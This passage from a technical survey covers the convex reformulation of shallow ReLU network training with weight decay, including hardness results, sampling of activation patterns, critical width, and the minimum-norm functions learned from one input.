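The programme has 2dP unknowns and 2nP linear inequalities. Pilanci and Ergen bound the running time of standard solvers by a multiple of d³r³(n/r)^(3r). At a fixed rank r this is polynomial in n, but the exponent, 3r, can be very large. Doubling the number of examples multiplies the bound by 64 at r = 2 and by about a billion at r = 10. Solving the programme exactly is therefore practical only for small problems or data of very low rank.

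*Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) proves that training a shallow ReLU network is NP-hard even with only two inputs, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. This is compatible with the result above, even at r = 2, because the number of neurons is part of the problem in their theorem and can be too small for the convex equivalence. Extra width can therefore make the global minimum easier to find.

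Training remains hard as the number of inputs grows, even for wide networks. In *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training*, Wang and Pilanci (2023) proved that, for classification with weight decay and networks of at least the critical width, even getting within about 0.6 percent of the minimum objective is NP-hard in the worst case. The difficulty comes from the dual constraint, because checking it requires finding the direction with the largest correlation. If all entries of ρ are positive, this means choosing the subset of examples whose vectors ρ_i x_i have the longest sum. That choice has the same form as Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest total weight.

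Some datasets are easier than the worst case. If inputs from the same class never have a negative inner product and inputs from different classes never have a positive one, Wang and Pilanci show that an exact solution with at most two neurons can be found in polynomial time. If only the second condition holds, they give a randomised algorithm that gets within about 25 percent of the optimum.

*Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives another exact rewriting, which turns the training of a wide enough network into a copositive programme. Copositive programmes are convex but NP-hard to solve in general, so in practice the method relies on approximation and a rounding step.

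### Sampling the patterns

Pilanci and Ergen proposed reducing the computation by drawing random weight vectors, recording the activation pattern of each, and solving the programme with only those patterns. This fixes the programme's weight vectors for all other patterns at zero, so the minimum either stays the same or rises. *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that it stays the same if the sample contains the patterns that an optimal solution uses and the network is wide enough.

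One way to ensure this is to sample random directions until every pattern has appeared. Let θ be the probability that a random direction falls in the smallest region. Ergen and Pilanci prove, in effect, that (1/θ) ln(P/ε) draws are enough to find all P patterns with probability at least 1 − ε. In their three-point example, the smallest region covers an eighth of the circle, so 48 draws find all four patterns with 99 percent probability. But finding every pattern takes at least P draws, so this method does not help when there are trillions of patterns.

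Ergen and Pilanci therefore also reduce the rank. They replace X by its best rank-k approximation when listing the patterns, but keep the original X in the predictions. Let σ be the largest singular value that the approximation discards. For a loss whose slope is at most 1, the resulting network has an objective of at most (1 + σ/λ)² times the minimum. This bound is 21 percent above the minimum if σ is a tenth of λ, but 121 times the minimum if σ is ten times λ. The method suits data that are close to low rank, with fairly strong weight decay. Its running time is polynomial in n only if k stays fixed.

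*Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (Kim and Pilanci, 2024) gives a guarantee for far fewer patterns when the data are random. It assumes that the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, the ratio n/d is fixed, and d is large. With high probability, a number of random patterns proportional to the larger of m* and log n is then enough to bring the objective within a factor of order √(log n) of the minimum.

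Their proof first drops the cone constraints, which leaves an ordinary group lasso. For random data, the sampled version of this easier problem comes within a constant factor of the full version. Its solution may lie outside the cones, so they then write each weight vector as the difference of two vectors inside its cone. This leaves the predictions unchanged but can increase the penalty, especially if the cone is narrow. For example, if a cone in the plane extends 30 degrees to either side of its axis, a unit vector perpendicular to the axis is the difference of two vectors in the cone whose lengths sum to 2. If the cone extends only about 6 degrees to either side, the lengths sum to about 10. For Gaussian data, Kim and Pilanci showed that this increase is at most of order √(log n).

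The constants in the theorem are large. For n = d = 1,000 and a 1 percent chance of failure, it requires at least about 7,400 patterns, and the bound on the cone step alone allows the penalty to grow about 550-fold. The theorem shows how slowly the error bound grows with n, but the bound is not useful at this size. In practice, far fewer patterns can be enough. In a test with 300 examples and 10 inputs, where the full programme has more than 10^14 patterns, Kim and Pilanci found that about 30 sampled patterns were effective at lowering the objective.

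Pilanci and Ergen's experiments also support sampling, though they were small. On 50 points with two inputs, the exact programme reached an objective of 0.0026 in 118 seconds. A random sample of patterns reached 0.0028 in 1.5 seconds, and gradient training reached 0.0032 in 890 seconds.

They also trained on 106 images from two classes of CIFAR-10. With patterns from a network's random starting weights, the programme reached a lower objective than gradient training (0.0032 against 0.0042) but also a lower test accuracy (60.2 percent against 62.8). The best result came from combining random patterns with those of a network already trained by gradient training, which lowered the objective to 0.0022 and raised test accuracy to 66.8 percent. *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024) reports that a few thousand sampled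 patterns usually give test accuracy as good as or better than ordinary training, even on images.

Sampled programmes remain in use. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) applies one to preference learning and justifies it by noting that, under mild conditions, sampling leaves the optimal solution unchanged. For data of high rank the condition is not obviously mild, since a small sample has to include the right patterns out of an enormous number. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) bounds the loss from sampling for spiking networks, whose neurons emit all-or-nothing pulses. In its tests with only 23 training examples, 15 million random draws still did not exhaust the patterns. (Sampled programmes also help to describe the points where gradient training can stop, which a later section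 covers.)

### Networks with other structures

Ergen and Pilanci give exact convex programmes for networks with several outputs and for some convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter to every patch of an image. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels of a single-channel image has nine inputs, so the rank is at most 9 however large the image is. The bound on computation is then polynomial, although it grows as the 27th power of the number of patches. The penalty depends on the network's structure, and for some convolutional networks without ReLUs it is the trace norm from the matrix factorisation analogy.

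For deeper networks, *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) lists exact programmes for three-layer convolutional networks and for several three-layer ReLU networks in parallel, and adds one for linear networks with a narrow middle layer. Replacing the ReLU with a quadratic function makes the problem much easier. Kuelbs and colleagues describe a programme for this case whose unknowns are two symmetric matrices, each with d + 1 rows. The programme needs no list of patterns, and a network with at most 2(d + 1) neurons can reach the global minimum.

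## How many neurons are enough, and what changes when there are more?

A network with n neurons, one for each training example, can reach a training objective as low as a network of any width can. The critical width m* is often smaller than n and depends on both the data and λ. Adding neurons beyond m* does not lower the minimum, but it changes the set of networks that attain it.

### Why n neurons are enough

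Scale each neuron's input weights to length 1, so that a single positive strength s_j gives its size. Let g_j be the list of the neuron's outputs on the n training examples, with the signs reversed if its output weight is negative. The network's training predictions are then

f = Σ_j s_j g_j

and its penalty is λ Σ_j s_j.

Each g_j is a vector of n numbers, and any n + 1 such vectors are linearly dependent. So if the network has more than n neurons, some numbers β_j, not all zero, satisfy Σ_j β_j g_j = 0. We can reverse all their signs if their sum is negative, so we can assume the sum is at least zero, which means at least one β_j is positive. We change every strength from s_j to s_j − tβ_j and raise t from zero until one strength reaches zero. This keeps the predictions the same and does not raise the total strength, and we can then delete the neuron whose strength is zero. Repeating this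 leaves at most n neurons.

For example, suppose there are two training inputs and three neurons of strength 1, with output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The predictions are 2 and 2. Because (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, 1) = 0, we can lower the strengths of the first two neurons and raise the strength of the third by the same amount without changing the predictions. When the first two strengths reach 0, the third is 2, so the total strength has fallen from 3 to 2.

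The argument is a version of Carathéodory's theorem, which also covers networks of infinite width. Pilanci and Ergen state both m* ≤ n and m* ≤ n + 1, as do Mishkin and Pilanci (2023) in *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks*. Both limits are correct, but n is sharper. The limit n + 1 comes from the usual form of the theorem, which says that any weighted average of points in n-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them. The weights in an average must sum to exactly 1, which here would hold the total strength fixed. Satisfying this extra equation can take one more neuron. Training only requires that the total strength not rise, so n neurons are enough.

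Some datasets need all n neurons, but others need far fewer. With one input and no biases, two neurons are enough for any number of examples, because all neurons with a positive input weight share one output vector, apart from its sign, and those with a negative input weight share another.

Mishkin and Pilanci also used the argument to develop a method for shrinking trained networks. When no exact dependence between the neurons remains, the method removes a neuron anyway and adjusts the others to replace as much of its output as possible. On several small classification datasets and two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the method preserved test accuracy better than deleting the smallest neurons or random ones.

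### Below and above the critical width

In the earlier example, the training inputs are 1 and −1, the targets are 2 and 1, and the network has no biases. With two or more neurons, each optimal prediction is the target minus λ, or zero if that is negative. A network with one neuron can fit only one of the examples, and its objective is lowest when it fits the one with target 2.

| λ | Predictions with two or more neurons | Lowest objective, one neuron | Lowest objective, two or more | m* |
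|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 and 0.9 | 0.695 | 0.29 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.375 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 2.375 | 2.375 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Weight decay determines how much of the available width the best network uses. The critical width is 2 when λ < 1, 1 when 1 ≤ λ < 2, and 0 when λ ≥ 2. The gain from the second neuron is ½(1 − λ)², which shrinks to zero as λ rises to 1, and a third neuron makes no further difference.

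In general, the last of these thresholds is the largest absolute correlation between any neuron direction and the targets. The zero network's errors are the targets themselves, so it is optimal when λ is at least this large. In the example, the largest correlation is 2.

Having fewer than m* neurons raises the objective and can also make the solution unstable. Mishkin and Pilanci proved that for some datasets the predictions of the best network jump as λ changes. This happens with one neuron if we move the second input from −1 to −3. The neuron can lower the objective by ½(2 − λ)² if it fits the first example, or by (3 − λ)²/18 if it fits the second. Fitting the first is better when λ is below 1.5, and fitting the second is better above that, so the optimal predictions jump from 0.5 and 0 to 0 and 0.5 at λ = 1.5. With two neurons, both predictions shrink gradually as λ grows. Jumps matter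 because people usually choose λ by trying a grid of values, which works poorly if the solution changes abruptly between them.

If the loss is strictly convex, as squared error is, all optimal networks with at least m* neurons make the same predictions on the training set, though they may disagree elsewhere. If two of them made different predictions on the training set, averaging their measures would average their predictions. The result would have a training loss below the average of their two losses, and a penalty no higher than the average of their two penalties. Its objective would then be below the minimum, which is impossible at any width.

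### The polytope of optimal networks

Because all optimal networks make the same training predictions, they also have the same errors ρ = y − f. From the dual problem, we know that every active neuron must have a correlation of λ or −λ with these errors. Within one activation pattern the correlation is linear in the direction, so at most one direction of unit length can reach λ and at most one can reach −λ. This leaves finitely many directions that active neurons can use.

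Only the strengths can still vary. They must be zero or more and satisfy Σ_j s_j g_j = f. All such choices have the same penalty, because each usable neuron satisfies ρ·g_j = λ, so λ Σ_j s_j = ρ·f. Mishkin and Pilanci concluded that the solutions of the convex programme form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces, such as a line segment, a polygon or a cube. Its corners are the solutions whose output vectors are linearly independent, so pruning cannot remove any neuron without changing the predictions.

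Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, give an example with two training points, at −√3 and √3. Both have target 1, the penalty includes the biases, and λ is 0.1. Every optimal network predicts 0.95 at both points, and only three directions are usable:

- a flat neuron, with zero input weight, whose output is 1 at both points;
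- a neuron that slopes up to the right, whose output is 2 at √3 and 0 at −√3;
- its mirror image, which slopes up to the left.

If each sloping neuron has strength q, the flat neuron must have strength 0.95 − 2q for the network to give the right predictions, so the total strength is 0.95 for every q. The polytope is a line segment from the flat neuron alone (q = 0) to the two sloping neurons alone (q = 0.475).

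These two ends are very different functions. The flat neuron alone gives 0.95 everywhere. The sloping pair gives 0.475 at x = 0, 0.95 at the training points, and about 4.35 at x = 10. Both have an objective of 0.0975, so weight decay does not favour either. When Kim and colleagues trained networks of three and five neurons on this example by gradient descent, different runs reached different optimal functions, and some stopped at a local minimum.

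The example is symmetric, which makes a tie more likely. Kim and colleagues conjecture that data drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have a unique solution with probability 1, apart from the order and splitting of neurons. But Mishkin and Pilanci searched the optimal sets for ten small, real classification datasets, and the best and worst networks they found for each differed in test accuracy by 5 to 26 percentage points. The gap was at least 20 points on four of the datasets. This may be because such datasets often contain categories and rounded measurements, which make exact ties more common than in continuous data.

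Few of these differences would help someone choose a good network. On seven of the ten datasets, Mishkin and Pilanci found the most accurate network by selecting on test-set error, which is not possible in practice. Selecting by error on a separate validation set never did better than taking the solution that spreads its strength most evenly over the usable directions.

### How the optimal set changes with width

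A network with m neurons can represent only the points of the polytope that need at most m neurons. Different corners can need different numbers of neurons. The smallest number is m*, and Kim and colleagues call the largest M*. Formally, M* is the largest number of active neurons in any optimal solution where those neurons' output vectors on the training data are linearly independent, so it is at most n. In their example, m* is 1 and M* is 2.

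This also means pruning does not always end at the smallest optimal network. In the example, pruning a network with all three neurons active can leave either one neuron or two. Mishkin and Pilanci describe the corner networks as having the smallest width, which is true only if all corners use the same number of neurons. To find m* with certainty, Kim and colleagues propose checking every set of usable directions, starting with the smallest.

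They proved that the set of optimal weights changes in steps as the width grows. The result requires a strictly convex loss and a λ small enough that the best network is not zero:

- At m = m*, only finitely many settings of the weights are optimal.
- From m* + 1 neurons, some optimal settings form a continuum, so we can move gradually from one to another while every network on the way stays optimal.
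- At m = M*, at least one optimal setting is isolated, with no such path to any other.
- From M* + 1 neurons, no optimal setting is isolated, and a path joins each one to every reordering of its neurons.
- From min(m* + M*, n + 1) neurons, a path joins every optimal setting to every other.

In the example with the flat and sloping neurons, a one-neuron network has a single optimal setting, the flat neuron. Two neurons can split the flat neuron between them in any proportion, so these optimal settings form a continuum. The sloping pair is also optimal, but it is isolated, because shifting any of its strength to the flat neuron would require a third neuron. With three neurons, we can move continuously from the flat neuron to the sloping pair through mixtures of the two. The set of optimal settings is then connected, in agreement with the theorem, since m* + M* and n + 1 are both 3.

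The general proof uses similar moves. A spare neuron with zero weights can gradually take over the strength of another neuron, which frees that neuron's place for a third. Enough moves of this kind produce any reordering. To join two different solutions, we can prune each one to a corner and then move in a straight line from there to the smallest corner. A mixture of two such corners needs at most M* + m* neurons. Reaching the limit n + 1 takes a longer argument, which exchanges the neurons of one solution for those of the other a few at a time and prunes along the way. (What these paths imply for gradient training is the subject of a later section.)

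If the solution is unique apart from reordering and splitting, m* and M* are equal and there are fewer steps. For the inputs 1 and −1 with λ = 0.5, m* and M* are both 2. A two-neuron network then has exactly two optimal settings, which contain the same two neurons in opposite orders. Adding a third neuron connects these settings.

Eshima and Yamada worked out the full set of optimal weights for a network with one input and no biases, with and without weight decay. They assume that the best slope is nonzero on each side of zero. A network with m neurons has 2m weights, and fitting the data as well as possible fixes only the two slopes. Without weight decay, the optimal weights of a wide network therefore form an unbounded set of dimension 2m − 2. Weight decay also requires |a_j| = |w_j| for every neuron, which reduces the dimension by another m, to m − 2. This set is bounded because all its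 members have the same sum of squares.

Weight decay has less effect on connectivity here. If both slopes stay nonzero under the penalty, the optimal set is in two pieces for two neurons and in one piece for three or more, with or without decay. (Eshima and Yamada list the optimal set as empty for one neuron. This only means that one neuron cannot produce both slopes. A best one-neuron network still exists, such as the one with objective 1.375 above.)

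### Dividing the output by a factor that grows with width

Once m reaches m*, adding neurons leaves the best objective value unchanged, unless the network's output includes a factor that depends on its width. Theorists often divide the output by a number α to keep it from growing as they add neurons. They typically use α = √m to study networks whose neurons barely move during training, and α = m for those whose neurons move substantially.

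To compute the same function after this division, the neurons need α times as much total strength. If s_j are the strengths that would produce the function without the division, the penalty is now

αλ Σ_j s_j

The effective penalty is αλ, and the best function depends on α and λ only through this product, provided the network has enough neurons.

If λ is 0.01 and α = m in the example with inputs 1 and −1, the effective penalty is m/100. At a width of 50, the penalty is 0.5 and the optimal predictions are 1.5 and 0.5. At a width of 150, the optimal predictions fall to 0.5 and 0, and from 200 neurons on, the best network is zero everywhere. The best network therefore fits the data worse as the width grows. With α = √m, it does not become zero everywhere until the width reaches 40,000.

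When α = m, the best function stays the same at every width only if λ shrinks in proportion to 1/m. If λ shrinks faster, the effective penalty goes to zero and the solution approaches a minimum-norm interpolant, a function of least norm among those that fit the training data exactly. If λ shrinks more slowly, the solution eventually collapses to zero.

Eshima and Yamada's collapse theorem applies to any number of inputs and any convex loss that is always finite. They set α = m^a and λ = m^(−δ), so that αλ = m^(a−δ), and the condition for collapse is δ < a. The proof compares how much a network can reduce the loss with how much its weights add to the penalty. For squared error, convexity means that predictions f can lower the loss by at most ‖y‖‖f‖ compared with the zero network. Let σ be the largest singular value of X. A neuron's output vector has length at most σ|a_j|‖w_j‖/α, which by the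 inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives

‖f‖ ≤ (σ/2α) Σ_j (‖w_j‖² + a_j²)

The loss can therefore fall by at most σ‖y‖/(2α) times the sum of squared weights, while the penalty rises by λ/2 times the same sum. If αλ is greater than σ‖y‖, every nonzero network has a higher objective than the zero network.

This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. In the two-point example, σ‖y‖ is √2 × √5, or about 3.16, while the true threshold is 2. With λ = 0.01 and α = m, the proof guarantees collapse with 317 or more neurons, but 200 are enough.

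The slope formula for one input and no biases still holds, with αλ in place of λ. On each side of zero, the neurons' squared input weights sum to α times the absolute value of the slope. So if α = m and λ shrinks as 1/m, the function stays the same, but the length of the weight vector grows as √m.

### Collapse in experiments

Eshima and Yamada tested whether networks also collapse to zero when trained, using MNIST and the six-input yacht hydrodynamics data. They trained networks of 64 to 2,048 neurons, and some wider ones on the yacht data, with α equal to √m or m. They used SGD and AdamW. AdamW is a version of Adam that leaves the penalty out of the loss and instead multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step.

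SGD drove the weights to zero when λ was greater than 1/α, but AdamW did not. One test used 1,024 neurons, α = 1,024 and 100,000 passes through the yacht data. The same difference appeared at other widths and scalings, and on MNIST. The exact threshold also depends on the data, and is 2/α in the two-point example. (Eshima and Yamada's description of the experiments gives the condition for collapse as δ > a, which reverses the inequality in their theorem. Since λ = m^(−δ), λ > 1/α corresponds to δ < a.)

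AdamW does not minimise the penalised objective, so its result does not conflict with the theorem. The test of ordinary Adam is more informative about training, because the loss included the penalty and Adam still missed the global minimum.

Eshima and Yamada suggest that avoiding collapse may help explain AdamW's success, but they do not identify the mechanism. The evidence for this is limited, because in these experiments collapse occurs only when λ is too large for the chosen α, and lowering λ would also prevent it.

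Research on large language models suggests one possible mechanism. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how AdamW's weights settle at a size where the shrinking from weight decay balances the growth from the gradient steps. This size is typically about √(η/λ), or 0.1 for a learning rate η of 0.01 and a weight decay λ of 1. It is never zero, because AdamW rescales its steps so they do not shrink with the gradients. This explanation is untested for shallow networks, but it fits what Eshima and Yamada observed.

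### Adjusting weight decay with width in practice

Developers of large models often tune the learning rate on a narrow network and then transfer it to a wide one. A common recipe, the maximal update parameterisation (μP), reduces the learning rate in inverse proportion to width. Under AdamW, this also weakens the weight decay, because each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient.

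Kosson and colleagues trained LLaMA language models of different widths. They found that a learning rate η tuned at one width, and reduced in proportion as the network widens, works well only if the weight decay λ rises enough to keep ηλ constant. For a network 16 times as wide, this means dividing η by 16 and multiplying λ by 16. Several earlier experiments had suggested the same rule. *GQA-μP* (2026) derives it by requiring the gradient step and the decay step to scale equally with width.

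This looks like the opposite of the result for α = m, where λ has to fall as the network gets wider, because λ has a different role in the two cases. In the theory of shallow networks, λ sets how heavily an objective penalises large weights, and the theory studies which function minimises that objective. Kosson and colleagues argue that under AdamW, weight decay acts mainly as a second learning rate. Once the weights have settled, the size of each update relative to the weights is proportional to √(ηλ), so keeping ηλ constant makes networks of different widths change at the same relative speed.

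## What function is learned from one input?

When a network has a single input, we can draw the function it learns, and the variation norm has a simple geometric meaning. If the biases are not penalised and the width is unlimited, the norm is the total change in the function's slope, with a correction for the slopes at the two ends. Savarese, Evron, Soudry and Srebro derived this in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019).

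### The slope-change formula

The neuron a max(0, wx + b) is flat on one side of the point −b/w and has slope aw on the other. That point is a knot, where a piecewise linear function changes slope. As x increases past the knot, the slope changes by aw if w is positive (from 0 to aw) and by −aw if w is negative (from aw to 0). In both cases the change is a|w|, and its size is |a||w|, the strength of the neuron.

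The slope changes of the neurons add up to those of the whole function. Neurons that share a knot can partly cancel, but cancelling only wastes strength, so for any network

Σ_j |a_j||w_j| ≥ ∫ |f″(x)| dx

The integral is the total slope change, which is the sum of the absolute changes in slope at the knots. For example, a function whose slope goes from 0 to 3 and then to 1 has a total slope change of 3 + 2 = 5.

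The correction is needed because a neuron can be active on either side of its knot. Two neurons active on opposite sides can produce the same slope change at the same knot, but their outputs then differ by a straight line. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. This line has no knots, but the network needs two neurons to produce it.

Far to the right, only the right-facing neurons are active, so the slope there, f′(∞), is the sum of their slope changes. Far to the left, the slope f′(−∞) is minus the sum for the left-facing ones. In f′(−∞) + f′(∞), every neuron's slope change therefore appears once, with a plus or a minus sign, so this sum cannot exceed the total strength in size either. Savarese and colleagues proved that the larger of the two lower bounds is always the exact norm:

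norm of f = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| )

The correction can change what the network learns. Suppose the data are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The straight line through them has norm 2, but max(0, x) also fits both points and has norm 1. Many theorists avoid the correction by adding a straight line cx + d to the network without penalising c or d. With this free linear term (also called a free skip connection), the norm is just the total slope change.

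### All the functions with the lowest norm

Suppose the network has to fit n points exactly, ordered from left to right, and let s_i be the slope of the line from point i to point i + 1. By the mean value theorem, any smooth function through the points has slope s_i somewhere between those two. Its total slope change is therefore at least

Σ_i |s_{i+1} − s_i|

The bound also holds for functions with knots, because rounding off the corners very slightly does not change the total. Joining the dots with straight lines, and extending the first and last lines outwards, reaches the bound exactly. With a free linear term, joining the dots is therefore always a minimum-norm interpolant. (Without one it still is, but the slopes outside the data may have to change, as in the two-point example.)

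The function that joins the data points with straight lines is often not the only one that minimises the weight decay penalty. Take the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The slopes between them are 0, 1 and 2, so joining them gives knots at x = 1 and x = 2 and a total slope change of 2. The function 2 max(0, x − 1.5) also passes through all four points, and its slope changes by the same total, from 0 to 2 at a single knot. The two end slopes sum to 2 for both functions, so the correction for end slopes is also the same. Weight decay with free biases therefore penalises both functions equally, although at x = 1.5 the first predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 0.

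Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues (2020) showed in *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data* that when the line joining the dots bends the same way at two neighbouring data points, the two bends can always be merged into a single knot between them. The new knot's slope change is the sum of the two original slope changes, and its position is the average of the two points' positions, weighted by those slope changes.

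A knot can also spread out into a curve. In the example, the slope can rise steadily from 0 to 2 between x = 1 and x = 2, which gives the parabola (x − 1)² there. The total slope change is still 2, and curves never achieve a smaller total than knots can. A finite network is always piecewise linear, so it can only approximate the parabola, but at infinite width the parabola is an exact solution. According to Debarre and colleagues, the solutions are piecewise linear in the sense that each one is a mixture of piecewise linear solutions with at most n − 2 knots, or a limit of such mixtures.

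Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, described all the minimum-norm interpolants for networks with free biases and a free linear term. His rule looks only at whether joining the dots bends upwards, bends downwards or goes straight on at each data point:

- Before the second point and after the second-last, the function is the same as joining the dots.
- Between two neighbouring points that bend in opposite directions, it is a straight line. The same is true on both sides of a point with no bend.
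- Between neighbouring points that both bend upwards, it can be any convex curve that lies on or below the line joining them and on or above the extensions of the lines on either side. The curve must also stay convex across the whole run of upward bends.
- For downward bends the rule is the mirror image.

In the four-point example, the function is fixed everywhere except between x = 1 and x = 2. There its graph can pass anywhere inside the triangle with corners (1, 0), (1.5, 0) and (2, 1), as long as it stays convex.

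Width now affects which functions the network can produce. One neuron can only produce the function with a knot at 1.5, so the critical width is 1. Two neurons can also connect the data points with straight lines, and infinitely many can produce the parabola. All three functions have the same norm.

Savarese and colleagues trained networks of 20 and 100 neurons on the same ten points with very weak weight decay (λ = 0.00001). Both networks reached the lowest possible norm, 4.35, but learned different functions.

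Debarre and colleagues also worked out the fewest knots that a minimum-norm interpolant can have. Where the line joining the data points bends the same way at k neighbouring points, that run needs k/2 knots, rounded up. For 100 points on a parabola, joining the points with straight lines uses 98 knots, but 49 are enough. If the line doesn't bend the same way at any two neighbouring points, the minimum-norm interpolant is unique and no knots can be merged.

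The freedom that remains is limited. Hanin proved that no minimum-norm interpolant is ever steeper than the steepest line between neighbouring data points. So if the points come without noise from a function whose slope never exceeds L, and are evenly spaced 1/n apart, the prediction error between them is at most 2L/n. Knowing only L and the data, no method could improve on this by more than a constant factor. (When the data are noisy, an interpolant also fits the noise, and a later section deals with the resulting test error.)

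### Penalising the biases settles the choice

As the earlier example of max(0, x − 10) showed, a knot far from the origin costs more if the penalty includes the biases. A neuron with its knot at p has b = −wp, so its strength is

|a|√(w² + b²) = |a||w| √(1 + p²)

Each slope change therefore has a weight of √(1 + p²). Boursier and Flammarion proved that, with a free linear term, the norm of a function is exactly this weighted total:

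∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx

Without the free linear term, the formula has an extra term that depends on the function's end slopes and its value at zero.

In the four-point example, joining the dots now has a penalty of √2 + √5, or about 3.65. The parabola has a penalty of about 3.62. The function with a single knot has the smallest penalty, 2√3.25, or about 3.61.

The function with a single knot has a smaller weight-decay penalty because of the triangle inequality. With output weights of 1, the two neurons that connect the data points have weights and biases (1, −1) and (1, −2), and the single neuron that replaces them has their sum, (2, −3). The length of a sum is smaller than the sum of the lengths unless the vectors point the same way, and the vectors of two neurons with different knots never do. If the biases aren't penalised, only the first entry of each vector counts, and the two penalties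 are equal because 1 + 1 = 2.

The margin is just over 1 percent, and it depends on where the data lie. If we add 100 to every input, the two costs differ by only about 0.0000002. Training would then have to minimise the objective extremely precisely for the difference to have any effect.

Boursier and Flammarion show that, for networks with one input, a free linear term and penalised biases, every dataset has a unique minimum-norm interpolant. It also has the fewest knots of any interpolant if the line joining neighbouring data points never bends the same way at four points in a row. This condition tends to hold when the data come from a piecewise linear function, but it can fail for a smooth curve such as a parabola. They give an example with four such bends in which another interpolant has fewer knots.

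Their proof turns the choice of a function into a choice of slopes. Suppose the function has slope s at x_i and slope t at x_{i+1}, and let δ be the slope of the line between these two data points. If the function has just one knot in between, the cost of that knot is

√( (x_{i+1}(t − δ) − x_i(s − δ))² + (t − s)² )

Between x = 1 and x = 2 in the example, s = 0, t = 2 and δ = 1, which gives √(3² + 2²) = √13 ≈ 3.61, as before. Boursier and Flammarion added these values over all the gaps and proved that exactly one sequence of slopes minimises the total.

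They also trained networks of 200 neurons on a small dataset with λ = 0.001 and no free linear term. When the biases were penalised, the learned function had two knots, the fewest that could fit the data. When the biases were free, the neurons spread out, which made one corner almost smooth and added a knot at zero. They found that both versions learned sparse functions when the starting weights were small, which they attribute to a tendency of the training itself.

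It is less clear whether fewer knots improve predictions. Boursier and Flammarion believe they do, but point out that the known guarantees on test error usually depend on the norm, not the number of neurons.

### Where uniqueness fails

Kim and colleagues showed that Boursier and Flammarion's result can fail if we remove the unpenalised linear term, even if we still penalise biases. For any number of points from two upwards, infinitely many datasets then have infinitely many minimum-norm interpolants. One such dataset is the earlier example with inputs −√3 and √3 and equal targets, where a flat neuron has the same norm as a pair of sloping ones. An unpenalised linear term breaks this tie because the network can then produce the constant without adding to the norm.

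They also give a five-point example in which gradient descent on ten neurons reached different optimal functions in different runs. Some of the optimal functions in these examples have as many knots as there are data points, so an optimal function can be neither unique nor sparse. The predictions of the different optimal functions also diverge outside the range of the data. Boursier and Flammarion had found that the free linear term made little difference in their experiments, so these datasets may be unusual.

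With two inputs, uniqueness can fail even with a free linear term and penalised biases. Kim and colleagues also list biases as a requirement for uniqueness, but their example without biases has two inputs, so it does not show that biases are needed with one. With one input and no biases, every neuron has its knot at zero, and a free linear term leaves at most one minimum-norm interpolant. Uniqueness can fail for one input when the network has biases but does not penalise them, as the four-point example shows.

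### What happens as λ rises

The results so far assume that the network fits the data exactly. When λ is positive, the optimal networks still all make the same predictions on the training inputs. Debarre and colleagues treated these predictions as adjusted targets. The optimal functions for a given λ are the minimum-norm interpolants of these targets, so Hanin's rule applies to them too.

To find the adjusted targets, it is enough to consider functions that join the dots. With free biases and a free linear term, we minimise

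½ Σ_i (z_i − y_i)² + λ × (total slope change when joining the dots through the z_i)

where z_i is the prediction for example i. In the four-point example, both bends are upwards, so the total slope change is the last slope minus the first, or (z₄ − z₃) − (z₂ − z₁). Each prediction appears in this expression once, with a plus or a minus sign, so the penalty shifts each one by exactly λ. The predictions become −λ, λ, 1 + λ and 3 − λ.

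| λ | Predictions | Slopes between points | Total slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | −0.1, 0.1, 1.1, 2.9 | 0.2, 1, 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25, 1.25, 2.75 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 or more | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

As λ rises, the slopes move closer together and the bends weaken. At λ = 0.5 the bends disappear, leaving the least-squares line, the straight line with the smallest squared error. Raising λ further changes nothing, because a straight line has no penalty. *Piecewise linear regularized solution paths* (2007) works through the same kind of problem in the opposite direction, starting with the least-squares line at infinite λ.

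The penalty acts like the lasso, with the slope changes as its coefficients, so in larger datasets different knots can vanish at different values of λ. The number of knots generally falls as λ increases. Debarre and colleagues suggest choosing λ by comparing the training error with the smallest possible number of knots. Their algorithm solves the finite problem above and then merges knots wherever it can. The merging takes time proportional to the number of points.

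Without the unpenalised linear term, weight decay penalises sloping straight lines too. At λ = 0.1, the predictions are 0, 0, 1.1 and 2.9. A large enough λ flattens the function to the constant 1, the average of the targets.

Raising λ does not make the learned function unique. At λ = 0.1, with the free linear term, a function with knots at 1 and 2 still ties with one with a single knot at 1.5. If the penalty also includes the biases, the adjusted targets change, but Boursier and Flammarion's theorem applies to them, so the learned function is unique at every λ.

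### Penalties that favour fewer neurons

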